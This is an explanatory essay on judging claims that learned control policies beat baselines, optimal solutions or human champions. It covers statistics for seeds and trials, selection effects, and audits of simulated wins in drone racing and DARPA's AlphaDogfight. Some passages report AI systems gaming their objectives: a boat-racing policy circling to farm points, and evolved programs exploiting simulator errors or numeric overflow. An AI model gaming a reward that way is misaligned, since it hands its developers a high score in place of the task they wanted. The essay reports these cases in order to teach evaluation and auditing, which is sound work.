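When disturbances are random, researchers can find a lower limit on a controller's average cost by showing an optimiser all future disturbances before it chooses any commands. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) developed this into a general method in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) describes the version for costs, which simulates many scenarios, finds the lowest-cost commands for each and averages their costs. This average is a lower limit because the optimiser could always choose the same commands as an ordinary controller, which can't see the future.

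The limit is often weak. For the boat it is only 0.447, which would leave open the possibility that a policy averaging 1.65 was almost four times as costly as necessary. Brown and Smith (2022), in a tutorial with the same title, explain how to strengthen it by charging the optimiser for using information it shouldn't have. On the boat, a suitable charge at each step is

q × [(x + u)² + 1 − x(t+1)²]

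The first two terms in the brackets are the squared deviation we would expect at the next step without knowing the noise. The last term is what actually happens. For an ordinary controller the difference averages zero, so the charge costs it nothing. An optimiser that positions the boat to meet the next push does better than expected and has to pay for it. Minimising the cost plus the charge gives

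lower limit = 1.618 − (q − 1.618)²/√5

| q | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| 0 (no charge) | 0.447 |
| 1 | 1.447 |
| 1.5 | 1.612 |
| 1.618 | 1.618 |

The ideal q is the true cost of future deviations. Anyone who knew that cost exactly would not need a limit, but a rough estimate is enough. The three-step MPC calculation in the previous section gave a cost of 1.5 times the squared deviation for the remaining two steps. Setting q to 1.5 proves that the policy is within 0.038 of the best possible, and the actual gap is 0.032.

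This method is valid only if the scenarios have the same distribution of disturbances as the test, there are enough of them for a reliable average, and the solver finds the global optimum in each one. If the solver stops at a worse local optimum, its result is too high, and the supposed lower limit could be above what a real controller can achieve.

### The share of the possible improvement

Once we know the lowest possible cost, we can calculate how much of the available improvement a policy achieved:

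share = (baseline's cost − policy's cost) / (baseline's cost − lowest possible cost)

A share of 0 means the policy only matched the baseline, and 100 per cent means nobody could do better. For the boat policy that averages 1.65, the results are:

| Baseline | Baseline's cost | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1 | 5.316 | 99% |
| k = 0.3 | 2.137 | 94% |
| k = 0.5 | 1.667 | 34% |
| k = 0.6 | 1.619 | about −3,050% |

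The share is more informative than "1 per cent better than the baseline", which could mean a trivial gain or nearly all the gain that was possible. But the share still depends on the baseline. Almost any policy looks close to perfect when the baseline is very bad, and a small loss looks far too large when the baseline is nearly optimal. A paper should therefore also give the optimality gap, which doesn't depend on the baseline.

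If we know only a lower limit on the lowest possible cost, we can use that limit in its place. For a policy that beats its baseline, the true share is then at least as large as the calculated one. Against k = 0.3, this minimum is 93 per cent with the limit of 1.612, but only 29 per cent with the limit of 0.447.

The true share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a measured share above that points to noise or a mistake. Over 10,000 steps, the measured average of even the best boat rule has a standard error of about 0.027, so a reading of 1.60 would be unremarkable. A reading of 1.50 would be more than four standard errors below the true minimum, which noise could not plausibly explain.

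### The fastest possible lap

Racing engineers have computed optimal laps for decades. The usual method today divides the track into short sections and treats the car's state and the driver's commands at each point as unknowns. A solver then minimises the total time, subject to the equations of motion and the edges of the track. Höppke (2022), in *Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Lap Simulation*, collects three results for the Barcelona circuit:

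| Method | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|
| Multiple shooting, which simulates the lap in segments and joins them | 80.714 |
| Direct collocation, which enforces the equations at points along the track | 82.43 |
| Quasi-steady-state, which joins a series of steady manoeuvres | 82.904 |

The "optimum" lap times span 2.19 seconds, more than any margin by which a policy beat the best human in the two Gran Turismo projects. Differences between car models as well as methods can cause such gaps. The choice of "optimum" can matter more than the policy's lap time when calculating how much of the possible improvement the policy achieves. Suppose a baseline controller laps in 84 seconds and a learned policy in 82.5. The policy achieves 46 per cent of the possible improvement if the optimum is 80.714 seconds, 96 per cent if it is 82.43, and an impossible 137 per cent if it is 82.904.

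The comparison is meaningful only if researchers compute the optimal lap on the same car model that the policy drives. They should then replay the optimal lap's commands in the simulator to confirm the time, and repeat the calculation with shorter track sections until the time stops changing. Shorter sections make the calculation slower. By a formula that Höppke quotes, the collocation method needs about 50 seconds with points every 10 metres, but 26 minutes with points every metre. The Gran Turismo researchers couldn't do any of this without the game's equations.

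Even a careful optimiser's solution may be only a local optimum, so a policy could legitimately beat it. Starting the solver from the policy's lap helps check how close that lap is to the best possible. Höppke used learned driving strategies this way, to give the optimiser a better starting point. If the solver finds a lap half a second faster on the same model, the policy was at least half a second from the best possible. If it finds no improvement, the policy's lap may be optimal, or a completely different lap may be faster.

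## Is the margin larger than chance and selection would produce?

Every margin in the previous sections came from a limited number of training runs and test trials, so part of it could be luck. Researchers can also unintentionally inflate a margin by trying many versions of a policy and reporting the best one.

### Test episodes and training seeds

A learned policy's score varies for two reasons. The same policy scores higher in some test episodes than in others because the starting position and the disturbances change. Retraining with a different seed also produces a different policy, which may be better or worse.

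*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained policy to one laboratory rat and the training method to its subspecies. A thousand trips through a maze by one rat reveal a lot about that rat but very little about others. A company that wants to install one particular network needs many test episodes of that network. Someone who claims that RL beats MPC at a task, or who plans to train their own policy the same way, needs results from many training seeds.

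In *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs with the same seed on a simulated hovering task produced identical policies with identical scores. The scores from five runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 7 per cent of their average, although every policy faced the same test episodes.

Suppose scores have variance S between seeds and variance E between episodes of one policy. The average over n seeds, with m episodes each, then has variance

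S/n + E/(n·m)

If a task has a success rate of about 80 per cent, single episodes have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The table shows the standard error (the typical error in an average) for two ways of allocating 1,000 episodes on such a task when the seeds differ by 8 points.

| Test plan | Error in one policy's score | Error in the method's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 policy, 1,000 episodes | 1.3 points | 8.1 points |
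| 10 policies, 100 episodes each | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |

With one policy, even a million episodes would leave the error in the method's score at 8 points.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured variation between training runs and between test episodes by training two types of network from 30 seeds each. Detecting a true gap of 20 points between the two types would take 3 pairs of training runs, a gap of 10 points would take 11, and a gap of 5 points would take 43. Tripling the number of test episodes would only reduce the 43 pairs to 36. The task was a small grid world rather than a control problem, so other tasks will need different numbers of runs.

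### Confidence intervals from a few runs

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups as if they were different methods. A standard significance test found a clear difference between the groups (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), even though both used the same algorithm. This was one of 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the experiment shows that such a gap can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

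A confidence interval helps to guard against this mistake. Henderson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which estimates from the runs themselves how much their average might vary:

1. Record the scores of the n training runs.
2. Draw n scores at random from that list, putting each one back before drawing the next, and average them.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the averages is the interval.

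In one comparison on a simulated walking robot, one algorithm earned 44 per cent more reward than another on average, but the bootstrap interval ran from 81 per cent less to 112 per cent more.

The bootstrap can't make up for having very few runs. Suppose three training runs on the boat produce policies with average costs of 1.62, 1.65 and 1.74. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three scores with replacement, and one of them, or 3.7 per cent, picks 1.62 every time. That is more than the 2.5 per cent that a 95 per cent interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from 1.62 to 1.74. If scores fall symmetrically around the true average, all three runs land on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so this "95 per cent" interval would miss the true average a quarter of the time.

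An alternative is the t interval, which assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve:

average ± t × (standard deviation of the runs)/√n

Patterson and colleagues give t as 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten. For the three boat policies, the interval is 1.51 to 1.83. It includes costs below 1.618, which no policy can achieve, but it better reflects how little can be learned from three runs. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and say that even 30 can be too few when the scores are very lopsided.

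### The interquartile mean

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games for *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They found that comparing median scores reliably took 50 to 100 runs, while RL researchers usually did 3 to 10. When they re-examined results from a set of simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat.

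Since few projects can afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest:

interquartile mean = sum of the middle half of the scores / number of scores in that half

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. It varies less than the median from one set of runs to another, and a single extreme score can't dominate it as it can the ordinary mean. To compute the confidence interval, the paper resamples runs separately within each task and pools all the tasks, which works better than bootstrapping each task's few runs alone.

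In control tasks, dropping the worst scores can be a serious mistake. Suppose eight training runs produce policies that succeed in 12, 96, 97, 97, 98, 98, 99 and 99 per cent of episodes. The mean is 87 per cent and the interquartile mean is 97.5 per cent. The interquartile mean describes a typical policy well but hides the failure of one run in eight. Patterson and colleagues think it is most useful across many tasks, where a few trivial or impossible ones would otherwise distort the result.

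### Giving both controllers the same luck

A paired test removes much of the chance from a comparison by giving both controllers the same starting states and disturbances. For each episode i, the researchers calculate the difference dᵢ between the two scores, then put an interval around the average difference:

average of d ± t × (standard deviation of d)/√n

A strong gust makes both controllers worse, so it largely cancels out in the difference.

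On the boat, the rules k = 0.5 and k = 0.6 have true average costs of 1.667 and 1.619, a difference of 0.048. If each runs for 10,000 steps with its own random pushes, the measured difference has a standard error of 0.041, and the worse rule has the lower measured cost in about one comparison in eight. If both face the same pushes, the standard error falls to 0.006 and the better rule practically always has the lower measured cost. Getting the same precision with separate pushes would take more than 50 times as many steps.

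Using the same seed for both controllers doesn't always pair their trials. Patterson and colleagues point out that if the whole program shares one random-number generator, two networks of different sizes draw different amounts of random numbers during initialization and then face different conditions, so the environment needs its own generator. Researchers can't replay a gust for a real drone, but they can alternate the controllers on the same day so that both fly in similar wind and with similar batteries.

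### Do papers now follow this advice?

Some papers report uncertainty, but usually from few runs. *CIG* (2026) reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals, which it calls the community's accepted way, but uses only five seeds. *RL-IF* (2026) uses at least three seeds and reports standard errors. With three seeds, an error bar of one standard error on each side is only a 58 per cent confidence interval, even if the scores are normally distributed.

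*CRAX* (2026) trained each of its algorithms from 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks to see how the results would have differed with fewer seeds. The 95 per cent interval was about ±90 per cent of the average score with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

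Evaluation practice seems to be worse on real robots. *PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 about robots that act on camera images and written instructions. Most used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. The survey is only indirect evidence about the claims discussed here, because these papers are not about RL for control, but small samples matter for any robot. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that with ten trials, a success rate of 50 per cent is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, and 100 trials reduce this to about 10.

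Even good practice may not be enough to rank algorithms. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of RL benchmarks, found that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds per task.

### The best of many attempts

Suppose a team trains ten policies that are all equally good, tests each and reports the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best will on average lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, purely by luck. This advantage grows with the number of attempts:

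| Number of equal attempts | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

If ten boat policies all had a true average cost of 1.65, the lowest average measured over 10,000 steps would be about 1.60, which is below the theoretical minimum.

Usually the policies do differ, so the chosen one is partly better and partly lucky. If q is the standard deviation of their true quality and e that of the measurement error, then

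apparent lead of the best of ten = 1.54 × √(q² + e²)

true lead of the same policy = 1.54 × q²/√(q² + e²)

If q is 2 points and e is 4 points (the error from 100 episodes at 80 per cent success), the chosen policy appears 6.9 points better than average but is only 1.4 points better. The other 5.5 points would disappear in a new test.

The team can still install the policy it chose, but it has to retest that policy on fresh episodes and report only the new score. If the claim is about the training method, the team has to test the method on new seeds instead. Patterson and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for training settings, which is to try the candidates, choose one, and then evaluate it on seeds that were not used to choose it. Training ten policies and keeping the best is also a legitimate method, but its compute budget is ten training runs, and testing it requires repeating the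 whole process several times.

Henderson and colleagues found that it was not uncommon for RL papers to report only their top few runs. Selection of tasks is harder to notice than selection of runs. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) re-tested MBPO, a popular algorithm that adds experience from a learned model to its training data. MBPO beat SAC, the algorithm it builds on, across six tasks from one benchmark. On six of 15 tasks from another, MBPO never improved on a random policy, while SAC did, even though the two benchmarks use the same physics engine and have similar tasks. Running more seeds on the first benchmark would not have revealed this problem.

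### Comparing fastest laps

A fastest lap is the best of many attempts, and humans and AI systems rarely make the same number. In Fuchs and colleagues' first comparison, the human record was the best of more than 52,000 personal bests, each the fastest of all the laps that player drove.

Selection probably helped the humans here, because their laps varied far more than the policy's. Suppose a driver whose laps have a standard deviation of 0.48 seconds, like the skilled human in that project, is on average 1.5 seconds slower than the policy. If the lap times follow a bell curve, about one lap in 1,100 will match the policy's average. The policy's 0.15-second margin over the record is therefore a poor measure of how much faster it was on a typical lap. Real lap times don't follow a bell curve exactly, since a mistake can add many seconds but no lap can be faster than the car allows, so extra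 attempts help less than the table suggests.

A fair report makes three comparisons:

- **Best with best**, for the same number of attempts. If one side drove 1,000 laps and the other 20, researchers can draw many random sets of 20 from the 1,000 and average the fastest lap of each set.
- **Typical with typical**, using the median lap. Unfinished laps should count as slower than any finished one.
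- **Consistency**, meaning the spread of the lap times and the share of laps finished.

Comparing one algorithm's maximum score with another's score at the end of training can reverse a result. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published result for CURL, an Atari algorithm, used a scoring rule based on maximum scores, while the result for DER, an older algorithm, was its performance at the end of training. CURL appeared to be better, but under CURL's rule, DER scored far above CURL's published result.

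### Three wins in three heats

Suppose a policy races a champion three times and wins every heat. Evenly matched opponents would produce this result one time in eight. To find the lower end of a 95 per cent interval for the policy's chance of winning, we look for the probability p at which three straight wins would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.29

The policy's true chance of winning a heat could therefore be anywhere from 29 to 100 per cent. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends exact intervals like this one, or Wilson intervals, when a success rate is near 0 or 100 per cent, because the usual approximation fails there.

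| Wins without a loss | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 6 | 54% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 93% |

At 95 per cent confidence, it takes six straight wins to rule out an even contest. The result of the Abu Dhabi drone race needs the same caution. The calculation also applies to training runs: all 15 of GT Sophy's runs on Lago Maggiore reached superhuman lap times, so the chance that another run would do so is at least 78 per cent, again at 95 per cent confidence.

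The calculation assumes that the heats are independent. Heats on one afternoon share a track, a set of batteries and the champion's form that day, so three of them may provide less evidence than three separate contests. The organisers also have to fix the number of heats in advance, because a side that can stop when it is ahead will win more often than its skill warrants. Sequential tests allow early stopping without this problem. *Physical AI* describes one that needs up to 32 per cent fewer robot trials.

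Winning margins can provide much stronger evidence than a count of wins. If a policy wins three heats by two seconds each, and both sides' times vary by a tenth of a second, luck is not a plausible explanation. Reducing a measurement to yes or no discards the margin. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, detecting a 10-point difference took 11 pairs of runs using success rates, but 93 using a yes-or-no judgment of whether each run had "acquired" the task. Retesting the same saved policies changed that judgment for 8 of one network's 30 runs.

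### Averages that hide rare crashes

Rare disastrous runs can be easy to miss. Patterson and colleagues describe a simple navigation task on which about 5 per cent of the training runs of DQN, the Atari algorithm, ended very badly. The chance that ten runs include no such failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Most researchers who tried ten runs would therefore overestimate the average and report too small a spread.

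A confidence interval around the average narrows as runs accumulate, however bad the worst ones are, so it doesn't show how much individual runs vary. For readers who care about individual policies, Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, which estimates a range containing the performance of, say, 90 per cent of the policies the method would produce. This range stays wide if the policies perform differently. But it can still leave out failures that occur in 5 per cent of runs, so the paper should also plot every run.

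For a single policy, the cost of a crash belongs in the comparison. In the drone races on the Split-S track, the RL policy averaged 5.35 seconds per lap with 85 per cent success, and MPCC++ averaged 5.38 seconds with 100 per cent. If 85 per cent is the chance of finishing a lap and each crash costs c seconds, the RL policy needs

5.35 + (0.15/0.85) × c

seconds per completed lap. Its advantage disappears once a crash costs more than 0.17 seconds, and a real crash may end the race.

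A test without crashes doesn't prove that a policy is safe. By the formula used for the heats, 100 laps without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 3.6 per cent. Showing that a policy crashes less than once in 1,000 laps would take about 3,700 laps without a crash.

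## Does the advantage come from the task or from the simulator?

More seeds and test episodes reduce the uncertainty about how a policy performs in a simulator, but they don't reveal the simulator's errors, because every episode contains the same ones. A policy that benefits from faulty physics can succeed in every test episode and still fail on a real machine.

### Free energy and other bugs

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which a computer search found solutions that the researchers had not intended. Most come from evolutionary search, which keeps the best-scoring candidates and varies them. Like RL, it favours any solution that scores well, regardless of why.

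In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures. His simulator used Euler's method, which advances the physics in short time steps and treats velocity and acceleration as constant within each step. Some creatures twitched small body parts so fast that the errors from this approximation added up and drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

A body part that swings like a mass on a spring shows where the extra speed comes from. Without friction, its energy should never change. If it swings at w radians per second and each time step lasts h seconds, Euler's method computes

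new position = position + h × velocity

new velocity = velocity − h × w² × position

The energy is proportional to velocity² + w² × position². Putting the new values into that formula gives

new energy = (1 + w²h²) × old energy

The part therefore gains energy at every step without a physical source, and it gains more when it swings faster. The table shows how much its energy grows in one simulated second.

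| Swing speed (rad/s) | Steps of 0.01 s | Steps of 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 times | 1.001 times |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 1.1 times |
| 30 | about 5,500 times | 2.5 times |

Slow movements look fine at either step size, so a researcher who tests the simulator with ordinary motion would not notice the problem. A search that tries millions of movements would probably find some that expose it.

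In another case in the collection, Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to develop a program that would brake landing aircraft gently. The resulting program applied a braking force so large that it overflowed the computer's number format and registered as zero. It got a perfect score for a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft.

A policy can exploit a task even when the simulator has no bug. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a policy trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The policy found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. It was better than humans at scoring points, but not at racing. Correcting the physics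 would not have helped, because the boat obeyed the game's rules.

### Five to nil against an F-16 pilot

In August 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which learned policies flew simulated F-16 fighters. *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* (Host, 2020) reports that eight teams entered. The winning policy, from the company Heron Systems, then fought an operational F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", who flew in a virtual-reality simulator. The policy won five straight dogfights (DARPA, 2020). By the previous section's calculation for short contests, five wins are not quite enough to rule out an even match, but how the fights went makes one unlikely. Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* reports that in the fifth fight Banger switched to hard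 turns to get away from the policy's aircraft and lasted longer, but still never landed a shot.

Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) points out that the policies had perfect state information, which the simulator could only partly reproduce for the human pilot, Banger. In a real F-16, an enemy aircraft's position and speed can only be estimated from radar, other sensors and what the pilot sees.

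The policy also used a tactic that human pilots are not allowed to practise. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it turned straight towards its opponent, fired its gun and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, US pilots normally have to stay 500 feet apart and may not face off directly. The rule prevents accidents, but the Center says it also has a combat rationale, since destroying an enemy at very close range is itself dangerous. Sandboxx notes that no such limits apply in a real dogfight.

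Whether the tactic was an exploit depends on what the simulated fight left out. A real pilot who passes within 100 feet of an enemy risks dying in a collision even after winning the exchange of fire, and misjudging the enemy's position slightly could cause one. With perfect information, the policy could fly that close at little risk. The result is good evidence that the policy could out-manoeuvre and out-shoot a skilled pilot in that simulator, but weak evidence that it would have survived the same passes in the air. During the broadcast, DARPA officials said AI still had a long way to go before pilots would hand over control in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

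DARPA later put learned policies into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The safety pilots did not have to take over, but officials declined to say which side won. The flights showed that a learned policy could fly a real fighter at close quarters without an accident. They did not publicly show that it could beat a human pilot in a real aircraft, so the five-nil result still applies only to the simulator.

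### How to audit a simulated win

The easiest check is to rerun the trained policy with smaller physics time steps while keeping the interval between its commands the same. Changing that interval would also change how fast the policy reacts. If the score falls as the steps shrink, part of the original score came from numerical error.

The simulator behind MonoRace, the Delft drone that won in Abu Dhabi, illustrates one error to look for, because its motors respond too quickly. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that uses Euler's method with steps of 0.01 seconds. The drone's motors approach a new speed gradually, with a time constant of 0.025 seconds. In 0.01 seconds a real motor would cover 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent, of the distance to its new speed, but Euler's method moves it 40 per cent of the way. The simulated motors therefore respond as if their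 time constant were about 22 per cent shorter. This error probably did little harm, because the researchers varied the time constant by at least 30 per cent in either direction during training, so the policy could not rely on one exact value.

A second physics engine can reveal errors that smaller time steps can't, such as a bad model of how tyres grip or feet touch the ground. The policy should run in it without retraining. If performance drops sharply, the policy may have exploited a bug, or it may only have adapted too closely to one engine's details. The latter probably happened with the quadrotor policy that Kunapuli and colleagues trained with simplified motors. Even a good result doesn't prove that the physics is right, because both engines can share a wrong assumption. *Autonomous Drone Racing*, a survey by Hanover, Loquercio and colleagues (2023), describes a very common assumption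 that a propeller's thrust grows with the square of its speed and that air resistance on the drone's body doesn't matter. This fails at racing speed, where airflow from each rotor also disturbs the other rotors and the body. A full airflow simulation would capture these effects but takes too much computation for drone racing, so researchers often correct a simpler model with flight data.

Tracking energy can reveal simulator errors without a second physics engine. Over any stretch of simulated time, the system's energy can rise only by the work that the motors and outside forces do on it, minus the energy lost to friction. If it rises by more, the simulator has created energy, as in Sims's swimming creatures. The log used for this calculation can also be used to check whether the commands stayed within the limits of real hardware. Battery limits are easy to overlook. Hanover and colleagues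 note that a racing drone often draws more than 100 amperes, far beyond what the usual battery models can handle, and that voltage affects motor speed. A simulator with a constant voltage gives the policy full power until the end of the race.

Replaying a recorded run can expose errors in scoring. An auditor starts the simulator from the same state, sends it the recorded commands without running the policy, and checks that the movement and score match the original run. A mismatch is evidence of a fault only if everything else, including the disturbances, is the same. If the boat from the first section received its old commands with new random pushes, nothing would correct the new pushes, and the variance of its distance from the original path would grow by 2 at every step.

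Finally, an auditor can score costs that the objective left out, such as wear, heat or jerk (sudden changes in acceleration). On the boat, the metric charges for the size of each correction but not for changing it from one step to the next, which wears out a rudder. For the rule u = −kx, the average squared change between successive commands is

2k²/(2 − k)

| Rule | Cost on the original metric | Average squared change of command |
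|---|---|---|
| k = 0.618 | 1.618 | 0.553 |
| k = 0.5 | 1.667 | 0.333 |

If the penalty for each squared unit of change is more than about 0.22, the gentler rule scores better than the rule that was optimal on the original metric. A policy that wins by a few per cent on a metric that ignores wear could easily lose on one that includes it.

The MonoRace team ran into this problem on the real drone. An early policy switched the motors almost exclusively between minimum and maximum, since its reward included no penalty for doing so, and the motors overheated. Bahnam and colleagues first tried penalizing very low motor commands, then found that penalizing large changes in the commands worked better.

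### From a researcher's track to someone else's

A real flight tests all of the simulator's assumptions at once, including the ones nobody thought to check. In 2022 Swift, from the University of Zurich, became the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. It won 15 of 25 races against three champions and set the fastest time. That record is compatible with a true chance of winning anywhere from 39 to 79 per cent, so the evidence that Swift was faster was stronger than the evidence that it would win most races.

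Swift carried its own cameras and computer, but its training depended on a laboratory. Bahnam and colleagues explain that the Zurich team used motion capture to learn how Swift's sensor readings differed from the true values. MAVLab's announcement, *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, also says that the Zurich researchers controlled the hardware, the track and the conditions. Hanover and colleagues, some of whom worked on Swift, accept the word "superhuman" but add that the performance took place "in controlled conditions".

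At the April 2025 drone race in Abu Dhabi (not November, as DeGeurin reports), the organisers banned external positioning at every stage, and teams could not measure the track precisely. The organisers allowed the drone only a motion sensor and one camera. The camera's rolling shutter recorded each image line by line, so fast movement distorted the picture.

MonoRace turns these sensor readings into motor commands in several steps:

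1. The camera takes 90 images a second. The program cuts out the part where it expects the two nearest gates.
2. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate. A second program fits straight lines to the gate's edges and finds the corners where they cross.
3. The program knows the size of the gates and has a map of where they stand, so it can calculate the camera's position from the corners.
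4. A Kalman filter combines this position with the motion sensor's readings, giving more weight to whichever is more certain at that moment.
5. A small neural network, trained by RL in simulation, takes 24 numbers describing the drone and the next gates. It has three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands directly to the four motors.

Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the system had no preloaded map, but step 3 depends on one. The human pilots knew the course too, so the map was hardly an unfair advantage. But because the system had a map, the result doesn't show how well it would fly through an unfamiliar place.

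The vision system was less reliable than the team had assumed when training the control network. On the fastest successful flight, the program found enough corners to calculate a position in only 963 of 1,620 images. Hard manoeuvres also pushed the motion sensor past its limit of 16 times the acceleration of gravity, after which its readings could be badly wrong, and this caused several crashes. To address this, the team compared each reading with the acceleration predicted by a physical model of the drone, and used the prediction whenever the two differed too much.

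Loose camera cables also caused interference, which corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images in each of ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half of its images corrupted but crashed in the flight with 75 per cent corrupted. The simulator used to train the control network included none of this and gave the network perfect information about the drone's state.

According to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), where this type of control network originated, the Delft team first trained networks to copy mathematically optimal solutions. These networks flew perfectly in simulation but crashed the real drone, however much the researchers improved the model. RL with domain randomisation worked much better. For the competition networks, the researchers varied motor strength, air resistance and other properties by 15 to 55 per cent around their measured values. On the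 fastest lap, the real drone's forces and motor speeds differed substantially from the model's and sometimes fell outside a 30 per cent range, but the controller stayed stable.

### What the heat table shows

The race consisted of two laps through 11 gates. After a time trial among the autonomous teams, which MonoRace won, the best autonomous drones and the best human pilots met in a knockout tournament. The humans came from a championship held at the same event. The Delft team named each of its networks after that network's fastest real time, so M16 had completed the course in 16 to 17 seconds. These are the organisers' official times for MonoRace's three heats:

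| Heat | MonoRace | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s (network M17) | Vicent, no time |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s (network M16) | Killian, no time |
| Final | No time (network M16) | Yuki, no time |

MonoRace's fastest run was in the semi-final, at 16.56 seconds by the drone's own timing. No human recorded a time against it in that race, and neither side recorded a time in the final.

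A missing time most likely means that the drone did not finish. For example, the organisers list no time for the drone from the Korean university KAIST in its heat against Killian. Its team, Azhari, Han and colleagues (2025), report in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* that it got through only 8 of the 22 gate passages.

None of the published accounts explains how the organisers decided the final. Bahnam and colleagues give no rule for a heat that nobody finishes, and MAVLab's announcement reports only the victory. ESA quotes team member Robin Ferede as saying that "our drone crossed the finish line first". If he meant the final, that conflicts with the official table, but he may have meant the tournament. The organisers' release, reprinted in UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World's Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone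 Race*, says the drone "outpaced" the top human pilot. The winner may have been whoever got further round the course, but this is a guess.

So we have to compare MonoRace with human times from other heats. Killian finished in 24.07 seconds against the KAIST drone and in 19.71 in a later heat. Yuki finished in 23.06 and 20.74. A pilot listed as Platonair set the fastest of these times, 19.14. MonoRace's official best was 2.55 seconds (13 per cent) faster than Platonair's time, 3.12 seconds faster than Killian's best and 4.15 seconds faster than Yuki's.

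These margins are much larger than the ones in Gran Turismo, and MonoRace did it twice, with two different networks, so they are hard to explain by luck. They may still exaggerate the difference, because a pilot can win a knockout heat without flying as fast as possible. Once the KAIST drone had crashed, Killian only had to finish. The 19.14-second heat is better evidence, since both pilots were human and finished within 0.57 seconds of each other. Against MonoRace, the pilots may have crashed because they were trying to keep up with a faster drone, but the table doesn't show why they crashed. A time trial in which the humans flew the same two laps, with as many attempts as the autonomous teams had, would have settled which was faster.

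Live Science reports that MonoRace posted faster times than three former champions, but the organisers' results include no time for Vicent to compare with. A more exact claim is that MonoRace knocked out three former world champions and beat every human time listed above.

The result also comes from one team. Azhari and colleagues write that most of the autonomous drones, including their own, could not compete with the human champions. Their drone, which used MPC to follow a planned path, came third in the time trial with a time of 36.8 seconds. The team had put reliability first and did not push the drone to its limits, so this time is not a fair test of MPC.

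### Lap times transferred, crash rates did not

Bahnam and colleagues ran each network 100 times in the simulator, varying every physical property by 30 per cent. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones. All the networks succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of simulated runs, and M16 in 94 per cent.

| Network | Real flights | Success |
|---|---|---|
| M23, the most reliable | 43 | 88.4% |
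| M17, which won the time trial | 7 | 5 of 7 |

M23's real success rate is close to the simulated one, but the paper attributes most of its failures to hardware or development work, neither of which the simulator included. Both of M17's crashes came from the overloaded motion sensor. After the team added the correction, M17 finished all three remaining flights. The researchers conclude that simulated crash rates were the less useful prediction, because the simulator did not model errors in the drone's estimate of its own position.

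A simulator can predict speed well but safety poorly. On a successful run, the position estimate is roughly right, and the time depends on thrust, weight and air resistance, which the simulator models well. A crash often starts with a bad position estimate, and the simulator doesn't model estimation errors at all.

In these figures, the faster network was also the less reliable one. M23's best time was over 23 seconds, slower than three of the five human times above. M17 was faster than all five, but it made only seven flights, which are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 29 to 96 per cent. Bahnam and colleagues describe a clear trade-off between speed and robustness across their networks. This is plausible, but these two success rates alone are too uncertain to establish it.

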